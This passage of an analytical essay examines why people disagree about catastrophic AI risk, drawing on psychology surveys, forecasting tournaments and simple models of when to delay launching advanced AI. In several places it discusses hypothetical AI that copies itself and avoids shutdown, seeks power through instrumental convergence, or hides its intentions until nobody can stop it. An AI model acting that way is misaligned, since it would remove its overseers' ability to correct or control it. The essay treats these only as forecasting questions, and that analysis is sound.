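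The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, a persistent critic of the theory, concluded in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that these outlooks account for only 5 to 10% of the variation in how large people judge risks to be. If we used someone's outlook to guess whether they would rate a risk above or below average, we would be right 57 to 60% of the time. Sjöberg thought the theory's supporters had mistaken a statistically detectable relation for a strong one. He could explain 30 to 40% of the variation using people's attitude to the particular technology, their specific fears, and how highly they tended to rate risks in general.

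Sjöberg's comparison is a little unfair. A person's attitude to nuclear power is very close to their opinion of its risks, so naturally one predicts the other. Their view on whether society should have strict ranks is much less closely related to those risks, so even a weak link is interesting. But his criticism rules out the stronger claim that these outlooks are the main reason people disagree about risk.

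A small British study supports both sides. Claire Marris, Ian Langford and Timothy O'Riordan surveyed 129 residents of Norwich and published the results in 1998. Only 32% of the residents fit clearly into one of the four outlooks, and the others agreed with several or with none. The correlations between the outlooks and perceived risk were very low. Still, each outlook went with concern about a distinct kind of danger, as the theory predicts. So the four outlooks are more useful for describing extreme positions than for classifying people.

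### Expecting the end of the world

Primal world beliefs are about things in general, and cultural theory is about society and nature. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, asked more directly what people think will happen to the world. They developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then ran a main study with 1,409 Americans. They preregistered the main study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

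Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. The new questionnaire has 25 statements and measures five things:

- how soon the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural power will cause it
- how much influence the person has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

Nearly a third of the participants thought the world would end in their lifetime. The main study deliberately included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion, so its proportions may not match the country's. But StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) cites similar figures from national polls, in which 29% to 39% of Americans believed they were living in the end times.

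These people don't all have a fragile world view in the sense that Ana does. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divine ending and to think something better would follow. Someone who believes this might think civilisation is very robust and will last until God ends it. Participants with no religion expected the end to come later and rarely thought it would be good, but they agreed about as much as the others that humans could cause it.

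To see whether these beliefs affect reactions to real dangers, Billet and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of five categories of global risk. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) gives the examples of collapsing supply chains, natural disasters, nuclear war, pandemics and unregulated AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending 10% of national income on the problem, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

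People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. This counts against the idea that believers in a coming apocalypse stop caring about the future. Those who expected humans to cause the end also saw greater risks. Those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme action, which makes sense if they believed that people can do little to change a divine plan.

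People who thought the end would be good were more willing to tolerate the risks, as one might expect, but puzzlingly, they were also more willing to support extreme action against them, such as martial law. Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that people can bear threats that distress others if they believe that their actions matter in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. This explains their tolerance, but hardly their support for extreme action. Billet and colleagues found that neither religious fundamentalism nor belief in conspiracies explained the pattern.

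According to StudyFinds, beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. Both figures are higher than Sjöberg found for the cultural outlooks. If a single score captured the whole 15%, we could use it to guess correctly about 63% of the time whether someone rated a risk as more or less severe than average. The links remained after Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism.

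The link is strong partly because the questions are similar. One asks whether humans will bring about the end of the world, and another asks how severe the danger of nuclear war is, so agreeing with the first partly answers the second. The study also surveyed people only once, so it cannot show which belief came first. A person may fear nuclear war because she thinks the end is near, or she may have concluded that the end is near after reading about nuclear weapons.

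The results are limited evidence about AI. With five categories, only about 280 people would have answered questions about technological risk, and that category included disinformation as well as AI. The figures of 15% and 16% combine all five categories, so they don't show whether expecting humans to end the world is more or less strongly associated with fear of AI than with fear of a broken supply chain.

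### From a general outlook to a view of AI

Cultural outlook is somewhat connected to attitudes to AI. In *What Governs Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers about six uses of AI. Individualist values, egalitarian values, a general dislike of risk and a general suspicion of technology all helped to predict what people thought of these uses and of rules for them. However, the survey measured attitudes to particular applications, and a person can object to one without believing that AI threatens civilisation.

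An experiment on an earlier technology, published in 2009, suggests how such values might come to matter. Dan Kahan and colleagues asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, which most of them knew little about. Those who received no information had similar opinions whatever their cultural outlook, but those who read a balanced account of the possible risks and benefits split along cultural lines. Individualists who accepted social ranks became more favourable, while egalitarians who stressed the community became more worried.

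The experiment shows that the information caused the split, because Kahan and colleagues chose at random who received it. It does not show that people's outlooks caused it, since nobody can assign values at random. If people respond to information about AI in the same way, giving Ana and Ben the same report could move them further apart.

Personality seems to play a modest part. *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) found that younger and more agreeable people were more positive about AI, and that people inclined to believe in conspiracies were more negative. Even anxiety, the trait one would most expect to connect seeing the world as fragile with worrying about AI, would connect them only weakly if its correlation with each were moderate. For example, if both correlations were 0.3 and nothing else connected the two views, the correlation between them would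 be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. That would explain less than 1% of the variation, and researchers would need about a thousand participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

"Worry about AI" also covers different fears. An illustrator who has lost half her commissions and a student who expects AI to kill everyone may both tick "very concerned". For most people, the everyday fears come first. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of American adults rated AI's risks to society as high. The most common reason they gave was that AI might weaken human skills and relationships. Someone can take these concerns seriously and still believe that civilisation is in no danger of collapse.

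Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi measured concern about an AI catastrophe separately from concern about AI's present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Across the experiments, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

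These experiments provide better evidence of cause than any of the surveys, and they show that a minute spent reading headlines can shift what people say about AI and catastrophe. By contrast, Clifton and colleagues found that people's broad beliefs about the world changed little over 19 months. Many of the people whose answers shifted probably don't yet have a firm opinion for such a belief to support. This may be less true of people who have thought about AI for years.

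None of the studies described here measured both the belief that the world is Stable and the fear of extinction from AI in the same people. The nearest result in Clifton and colleagues' data is that people who saw the world as Interconnected, so that everything affects everything else, were a little more afraid of climate change. The association was 0.19, or under 4% of the variation. Manheim's argument that hidden connections make civilisation fragile gives reason to expect such a link, but the questionnaire asks whether "all is one", which is a more mystical idea than a practical connection such as a shared supplier of car paint.

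Researchers could easily test directly whether a general sense of fragility underlies fear of AI. They could give people the four statements about stability, then ask separately for the chance of extinction from AI, the chance of extinction from other causes, and how much they worry about AI at work. If general fragility is the explanation, people who see the world as fragile should also give higher figures for asteroids and pandemics. If they gave higher figures only for AI, something more specific would have to explain it. The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* project is studying how the public responds to catastrophic risks, including AI, and allows for the possibility that some people are indifferent to human extinction or even welcome it.

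Such a survey still wouldn't show which belief causes the other, because someone who reads about AI disasters every day may come to see everything as fragile. It would help to follow up with people whose beliefs researchers have already recorded, such as the young adults in the eight-country study, and see whether their earlier answers predict what they think of AI now.

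## What divides informed people who disagree about AI risk?

A forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022 came close to testing whether people fear AI because they see the world as fragile in general. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts how likely AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers were to cause a disaster by 2100. If the experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for every danger, they might simply see the world as more fragile, but if they did so only for AI, the explanation would have to be specific to AI.

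The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four stages. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with others in their own group, argued in mixed teams, and finally saw what other teams had concluded. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The organisers could not reward a correct forecast of extinction after the event, so on long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. They also paid prizes for useful explanations.

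According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The table compares superforecasters with specialists in each danger. The figures for AI come from Hadshar, those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and those for disease from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

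| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Ratio | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 6 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 4 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.9 | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 6 |

The specialists' estimates of extinction risk are six to eight times as high as the superforecasters' for AI, nuclear weapons and natural disease, and a hundred times as high for engineered disease. Only seven disease specialists answered those questions, so the ratio of a hundred could easily have been thirty or three hundred. The gap is clearly not confined to AI, so beliefs about fragility remain a possible explanation. The estimates for catastrophe fit that explanation less well, because the ratio is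 largest for AI and the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the specialists about natural disease.

Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, had wondered whether the experts would give higher figures for everything because they were bad at judging small probabilities, but on this question they didn't (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). This agreement is only weak evidence against the fragility explanation, because humanity's long survival limits how high anyone can reasonably put natural extinction risk, however fragile they think modern society is.

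### One worry or several?

Each danger had different specialists, so the table could also reflect people overrating their own subject. People who worry about nuclear war are probably more likely to specialize in it. But the 13 nuclear specialists and the 45 participants who were experts in something other than nuclear weapons or existential risk both put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%. The 45 gave a lower figure for extinction, 0.19%, which was still more than twice the superforecasters' figure.

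Comparing each person's forecasts across several dangers is a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasts were highly correlated across topics, with participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tending to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this might come from underlying beliefs about how fragile or resilient the world is, or about how well regulators respond to problems. If the correlation were 0.7, people's estimates for other dangers would account for about half of the variation in their estimates for AI.

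Such a correlation could also arise because people who read the same books and have the same friends come to worry about the same dangers, even without sharing a deeper belief about the world. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated these dangers as a group.

Fear of AI could also make the world look more fragile, which would produce the same correlation. Someone who expects very capable AI soon has more reason to fear engineered disease, because AI could help people make it. Williams suggests that some disease specialists may have been thinking of this, since they gave high estimates for engineered pathogens overall but estimates similar to the superforecasters' for particular routes, such as laboratory leaks. Forecasters also listed the effect of advanced AI on nuclear risk among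 their uncertainties.

A third possibility is that some people give higher numbers than others for anything very unlikely. In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as one in 10,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible to this effect because they were used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much less susceptible they were, so a ratio between two figures below 1% deserves some caution.

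### From catastrophe to extinction

People who see the world as fragile should differ from others most over what happens after the first damage. The forecasts allow a rough check, because dividing the figure for extinction by the figure for catastrophe gives the chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. (This is only approximate, since a ratio of medians need not match the median person's ratio.)

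The chance that a nuclear catastrophe would end in extinction comes to about 2% for the superforecasters and 7% for the specialists. The specialists thought such a catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but nearly four times as likely to cause extinction if it happened. The main uncertainty was how severely smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and destroy harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. Forecasters who expected people to survive pointed to Pacific islands, the Arctic and the southern hemisphere.

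For AI, the same calculation gives similar figures, 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the specialists. Nearly all of their disagreement is about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity at all. Even people who expect humanity to survive almost anything else seem to think that an AI catastrophe could be different. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that this is because AI might deliberately hunt down survivors. Remote islands, which offer good protection from a cloud of smoke, might not protect people from an intelligent opponent.

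A belief that civilisation recovers from shocks therefore explains a good part of the disagreement about nuclear war but rather little of the disagreement about AI. Fragility could still matter before a catastrophe, by affecting whether institutions notice a dangerous AI system and stop it. In the tournament's discussions, some participants expected governments to regulate AI effectively and companies to keep it away from critical systems, while others thought the pursuit of efficiency would override these precautions.

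### Eight weeks of argument

Four months of discussion changed few minds. Alexander noted that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a few months was too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread people over 59 questions instead of concentrating on the most important disagreements. He had also seen no one with much expertise in machine learning.

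Rosenberg and colleagues designed the follow-up to address such objections. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI argued online and met in pairs every two weeks, when each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a long series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

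The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The arguments caused little of the concerned group's change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The news had made these three a little more hopeful about how society responds to danger, and so changed how robust they thought the world was.

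Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the long run, or had different views of the world in general.

The disagreement did not seem to come mainly from misunderstanding. When the organisers asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, they gave similar lists. Both included, for example, the sceptics' view that killing everyone would be very hard. The sceptics' favourite argument was that extinction would require many things to go wrong. But as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out, the sceptics left out an argument that the concerned group put at the top of its own list, that survival would require many things to go right.

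Both groups were multiplying probabilities, but they disagreed about whether disaster or safety requires a long list of conditions. Suppose there are five safeguards against an AI disaster, and each fails independently. A sceptic thinks disaster would require all five to fail, and gives each a 25% chance of failing. The chance of disaster is then 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. A concerned person thinks a single failure would be enough, but gives each safeguard only a 5% chance of failing. Her chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. She thinks disaster is more than 200 times as likely as the sceptic does, even though she considers each safeguard more reliable.

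These numbers are invented, but they come close to the two groups' real estimates. A belief about fragility could matter here without anyone noticing it, because the two people could spend weeks discussing how reliable each safeguard is and never discuss whether the safeguards back each other up. Manheim's model of a system that fails if any part fails, and the reply that engineers build in spares, led to the same question.

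### Which answers would change a mind?

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years, some possible events by 2030 should bring them closer together. The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change someone's mind about the larger question. They narrowed the list and asked for forecasts on the best. To compare the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each one's value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty.

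In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks they are, have to average out at her present one:

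0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

If they averaged 22%, she would already have a reason to move to 22%.

A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). It is zero when a person is certain either way and highest at 50%. With logarithms to base ten, Alice's uncertainty is 0.217 now. It would be 0.258 if the answer to the crux were yes and 0.189 if it were no. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is about 0.213. She therefore expects the answer to remove about 0.0045 of her uncertainty, which is about 2% of what an oracle would remove by telling her whether the catastrophe will happen.

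That was typical of the best questions for the concerned group, though it sounds small. The sceptics couldn't have expected to change their minds much either. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance that it will rise above 1%, because that alone would put their present estimate above 0.1%.

One of the best cruxes for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates by 1.2 percentage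 points, from a starting gap of 22.7.

The groups' other cruxes were mostly different. War between major powers mattered a lot to the concerned group, whose median estimate was 40% if such a war happened by 2030 and 19% if it didn't. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this might reflect beliefs about the instability of the world, or an expectation that countries at war would race to build more powerful AI. The first explanation would suggest that the group sees the world as fragile. The sceptics' median moved only from 0.12% to 0.20%, although this is also a large proportional change.

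Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. The most informative question for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and one of the most informative for the concerned group was whether respected researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people expect trusted colleagues to change their views only after learning something important.

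Most of the cruxes run until the end of 2030 and can be settled earlier only if the answer is yes. By late 2026, the question of whether AI would solve new mathematical problems has a fairly clear answer, since AI has now proved several famous conjectures. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, but neither group thought it mattered much to the risk of extinction. The median sceptic expected to put that risk at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no, and the median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried after a yes.

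Few people are on record as having changed their minds since. When the institute asked some of the tournament's forecasters again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, most kept their old estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, but lowered it to between 20% and 25% after thinking about the tournament's results. He said this was as low as he could honestly go.

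Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that forecasters kept their views because people look for evidence that supports what they already think. Had they weighed evidence impartially, they should have moved towards each other over four months. The bias would be especially strong on questions about the distant future, where nobody will ever prove them wrong. As this explanation predicts, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The sceptics may have had the same bias, since they didn't move either, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that neither superforecasters nor experts were more accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved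 by mid-2025.

### The next thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own well-being to below four out of ten. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

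Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The sceptics put a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, on AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future: the concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need great physical abilities to do severe damage, or that many tasks would still require people.

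However, the new question covered both a longer period and a wider range of harms, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the agreement. Both probably mattered. If the sceptics' 30% reflected a constant risk over a thousand years, that risk would be about 0.036% a year, or 2.7% by 2100. That is more than twenty times their estimate for existential catastrophe by the same date. Much of their 30% must therefore be for harms that humanity would survive, unless they expect the risk to rise steeply after 2100.

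Either way, it would be odd for people who think the world is very robust to see a 30% chance of a disaster on this scale. Most of the sceptics seem to think that the world changes slowly and that people are very hard to wipe out, not that the world can absorb any shock.

### Slow change or a smarter species

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups' different starting points were the hardest part of their disagreement to reduce to forecasts. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within a few decades very unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that when humans spread across the continents, most of the large mammals there died out. On this view, humanity is in serious trouble as soon as something much more intelligent exists, and optimists need to explain why this time would be different.

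Neither starting point is simply a belief about fragility. Mammoths were robust enough to survive ice ages, and someone could think humanity just as tough and still expect it to lose to a more capable rival. The sceptics' starting point is closer to a belief that the world is robust. One sceptic's reasons for doubt included "humans being resilient and diverse in locations and conditions", and another thought that AI experts undervalued "very good but not perfect guardrails".

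The concerned participants were also more willing than the sceptics to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics wanted to see real examples of AI behaving dangerously. If an argument has six steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, there is only a 26% chance that all six hold. Sceptics tend to think that real arguments about the future are even less reliable, since each step may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed.

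Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether the concerned group's greater trust in long arguments reflected a difference in worldview. One pointed out that it would be a general difference only if the group trusted long arguments on other subjects too. If they did so only about AI, they might just be defending an idea they were attached to. Another thought the group had to argue at length because AI has never come close to wiping out humanity. A sceptic can simply point to the past, while anyone who expects the future to be different has to explain why, which takes several steps. The second reader is probably right about why the arguments are long, but as a third replied, that doesn't make them more reliable.

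Personality may explain some of the disagreement. The sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, so the organisers wondered whether they were more conscientious. A reader of the tournament's announcement guessed that the people worried about AI would score higher on neuroticism, because neuroticism resembles a strong prior that the world is dangerous. Nobody tested either group's personality or primal world beliefs.

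Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found a different main division, between those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Learning more might make them worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about the subject. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew instrumental convergence well, and several named it among the best arguments on the other side, but their median estimate of the risk barely moved.

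### How much does fragility explain?

Some of the tournament's participants later estimated the risk of extinction from AI, assuming that AI had advanced a long way by 2070. Their answers, which Hadshar reports, help to separate disagreement about how AI will develop from disagreement about what it would do to the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can cheaply replace human labour of any kind, and explosive growth means that world output in one year is at least 15% above its previous record.

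| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Explosive growth by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Explosive growth by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The ratio fell from about nine to less than two when the assumptions about AI changed. It should have stayed near nine if the specialists were more worried mainly because they saw the world as fragile. Much of this disagreement seems to be about how soon and how thoroughly AI will transform the economy. The groups' direct forecasts support this. Their median dates for advanced AI were only 14 years apart, 2046 and 2060, but the AI specialists gave a 25% chance of explosive growth before 2100 and the superforecasters 2% or 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations adopt AI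 slowly would, if correct, support the superforecasters on this point.

The table probably makes the agreement look a little stronger than it is. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a reason to think explosive growth is less likely, because people would have to survive long enough to measure it. One concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration gave this as a reason for lowering an estimate, and it may be why the specialists gave a lower figure for growth than for AGI.

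Agreeing about growth would narrow the disagreement much less among participants in the adversarial collaboration, whom the organisers had chosen because they disagreed so strongly. Assuming explosive growth by 2070, the median concerned participant put the probability of existential catastrophe at 26% and the median sceptic put it at 0.5%, a factor of about 50. Changing the definition of disaster didn't close the gap either. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. That gap is proportionally smaller than the one for existential catastrophe, so beliefs about survival and recovery explain some of the disagreement, but not most of it.

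Alignment accounts for more of the disagreement. If researchers solved alignment by 2030, the concerned group's median risk estimate would fall to 2%, compared with 24% if they didn't. People who feared AI mainly because they thought civilisation would break under any large shock would have less reason to be reassured, since well-behaved AI would still bring new weapons and upheaval. The sceptics' median would stay at 0.1% either way. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance, so they disagree about how dangerous it would be to go on without one, not about how likely it is.

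Beliefs about fragility could matter most to whether people think AI must be made completely safe. A sceptic who expects imperfect guardrails, timely warnings and correctable mistakes can accept some danger from AI, just as cities manage without a completely safe match. A concerned person thinks that one uncorrected mistake could end any chance of recovery. But that view might rest on a belief that AI would hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, rather than on a belief about how well people cope with fires or pandemics.

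Suppose we know only that Ana sees the world as fragile and Ben sees it as robust. The correlations in the tournament suggest that Ana is probably more worried about AI. But we would guess better if we asked them whether AI could make the economy grow by 15% in a year, and whether they would expect to notice in time if an AI system turned against the people running it.

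## How does background risk change how much AI risk is worth accepting?

Waiting to build advanced AI gives people more time to make it safe, but also exposes them for longer to nuclear war, engineered diseases and other background risks. Anyone who thinks those risks are large, and that AI would reduce them, has a reason to want AI sooner. Ana, who puts background risk at 20% a century, could fear AI as much as Ben does and still want to wait less.

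### A model of waiting

The following model, adapted from Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), illustrates when a delay improves humanity's chances. Let the background hazard rate be *b* a year before anyone launches advanced AI and *c* a year afterwards. The launch carries a one-off risk of existential catastrophe, *p*, which falls as people prepare. In Binder's version, a successful launch ends all danger, so *c* is zero. The only aim is to survive to some distant date, so wealth, health and happiness don't count.

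A delay of one year means one more year at *b* instead of *c*, which lowers the chance of survival by a fraction of about *b* − *c*. Meanwhile *p* falls. The chance of surviving the launch is 1 − *p*, so it rises by a fraction equal to the fall in *p* divided by 1 − *p*. Waiting therefore pays as long as

(yearly fall in *p*) / (1 − *p*) > *b* − *c*

Suppose *p* is 10% and AI would remove all background risk. Ana's hazard rate is 0.22% a year, so she should wait only while each year of preparation cuts *p* by more than 0.22% × 0.9, or about 0.20 percentage points. Ben's threshold is about 0.0009 percentage points. If a year of preparation would lower *p* from 10% to 9.9%, waiting would reduce Ana's chance of survival from 90% to 89.9% (0.9978 × 0.901), so she should launch now. It would raise Ben's to almost 90.1%, so he should wait.

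Ana and Ben would both wait for a while if preparation were more productive. Suppose *p* falls by a tenth of its current value each year, from 10% to 9%, then to 8.1%. Each year removes less risk than the last, so at some point another year of waiting isn't worth it. Ana reaches that point after about 15 years, when *p* is about 2%. Ben reaches it after about 66 years, when *p* is about 0.01%.

| Launch | Ana's chance of survival | Ben's chance of survival |
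|---|---|---|
| Now | 90% | 90% |
| After 15 years | 94.7% | 97.9% |
| After 66 years | 86.3% | 99.9% |

Ana would expect a worse result from waiting as long as Ben thinks wise than from launching today. Ben is willing to wait that long because he thinks very little else is likely to go wrong in the meantime.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If background risk never drops below some minimum, catastrophe is eventually certain without a launch, so at some point it becomes right to launch however dangerous the AI is. The same reasoning is more alarming when a government applies it to its own survival. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of destruction by its enemies would launch at an AI risk (*p*) of about 9%, if preparation removes a tenth of that AI risk each year. Binder points out that publishing a new safety technique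 could therefore backfire, by making AI just safe enough for a frightened government to launch when humanity as a whole should still wait.

### When a fragile world is a reason for delay

The calculation changes if Ana's view of the world also makes her more afraid of AI. In the forecasting tournament, people who gave higher estimates for other dangers tended to give higher ones for AI too. Suppose Ana starts with a *p* of 40% and Ben with 0.1%, and preparation still removes a tenth of the risk each year. The levels at which they should launch stay the same, because these depend only on background risk and on how fast *p* falls. But Ana, who sees the world as more fragile, now has to wait about 28 years to reach her level, while Ben waits only about 22.

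McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delaying AI tends to reduce total existential risk if AI risk is high relative to all other existential risks, and to increase it if not. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since a year's work can usually remove more from a large risk than from a small one. But if nobody could find a way to make AI safer, Ana would gain nothing by waiting, even with AI risk at 40%, unless she could reduce background risk by other means. McAleese also notes that delay can make things worse, through war or through a "hardware overhang", in which computing power builds up during the delay and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards.

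Everything so far assumes that a successful launch removes background risk. If it removes none, *b* − *c* is zero, and any progress on safety is worth waiting for, however fragile the world is. If it removes half, Ana's 15 years become about 21. *c* could also be higher than *b*. If AI helped people find the cheap weapons that Nielsen fears, waiting could be worthwhile even without any progress on safety.

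Ana can't assume that AI would help. About half of her 20% comes from new dangers, and AI would speed up the discovery of both those dangers and defences against them. The other half includes nuclear war, which has remained a danger for eighty years mainly because governments don't trust one another. An AI system might help verify a disarmament treaty, but governments would still have to want the treaty.

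### What is a safer century worth?

A high background risk also lowers the value of making AI safe, again contrary to what most people expect. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) questions the assumption that people who think existential risk is very high should also think reducing it is especially valuable.

Suppose each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and the risk of catastrophe is *r* in every century. If humanity gets through this one, it gains *v* for this century, an expected (1 − *r*)*v* for the next, (1 − *r*)²*v* for the one after, and so on. These add up to *v*/*r*. A measure that cuts this century's risk by *d* adds *d* to the chance of receiving that total, so it is worth *d* × *v*/*r*.

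At Ana's *r* of 20%, the total is 5*v*, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05*v*. At Ben's *r* of 0.1%, the total is 1,000*v*, and the same cut is worth 10*v*, or 200 times as much. Ana expects something else to end civilisation within a few centuries anyway, so saving it now gains less. Since a risk of 0.1% can't fall by a whole percentage point, the 10*v* figure makes sense for Ben only if this century also holds a one-off danger that later centuries don't, such as a 10% risk from launching AI.

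Without such an extra danger, Ana and Ben have equal reason to act. Removing all of this century's risk is worth 0.05 × 20*v* to Ana and 0.1 × 10*v* to Ben, and both equal *v*. Thorstad's central result is that, in the simple model, cutting the risk by a given proportion has the same value whether the risk is high or low. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a similar point in economic terms. A chance of extinction works like a discount rate, which makes later years count for less, so acknowledging the danger reduces the incentive to prevent it.

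The result assumes that every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous. If each century were worth 10% more than the one before, Ana's total would rise only from 5*v* to about 8*v*. The total would become infinite if value grew by 25% or more per century. A *Summary* of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum describes this as a race between rising value and accumulating risk.

Most people who think the world is fragile and also care greatly about protecting it reply that the danger is temporary. They believe humanity is in a "time of perils", when it can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to prevent that. If Ana's 20% applied only to this century and later ones had Ben's 0.1%, a percentage point would be worth 10*v* to her as well. But this works only if the danger passes soon. If the risk stayed at 20% for another twenty centuries before it fell, a percentage point would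 be worth only about 0.17*v*.

Some people expect advanced AI to end the danger, which amounts to believing that *c* is close to zero. This belief was Ana's reason for wanting AI soon, but it also gives her a reason to take great care over the launch, since a safe launch would secure a very long future.

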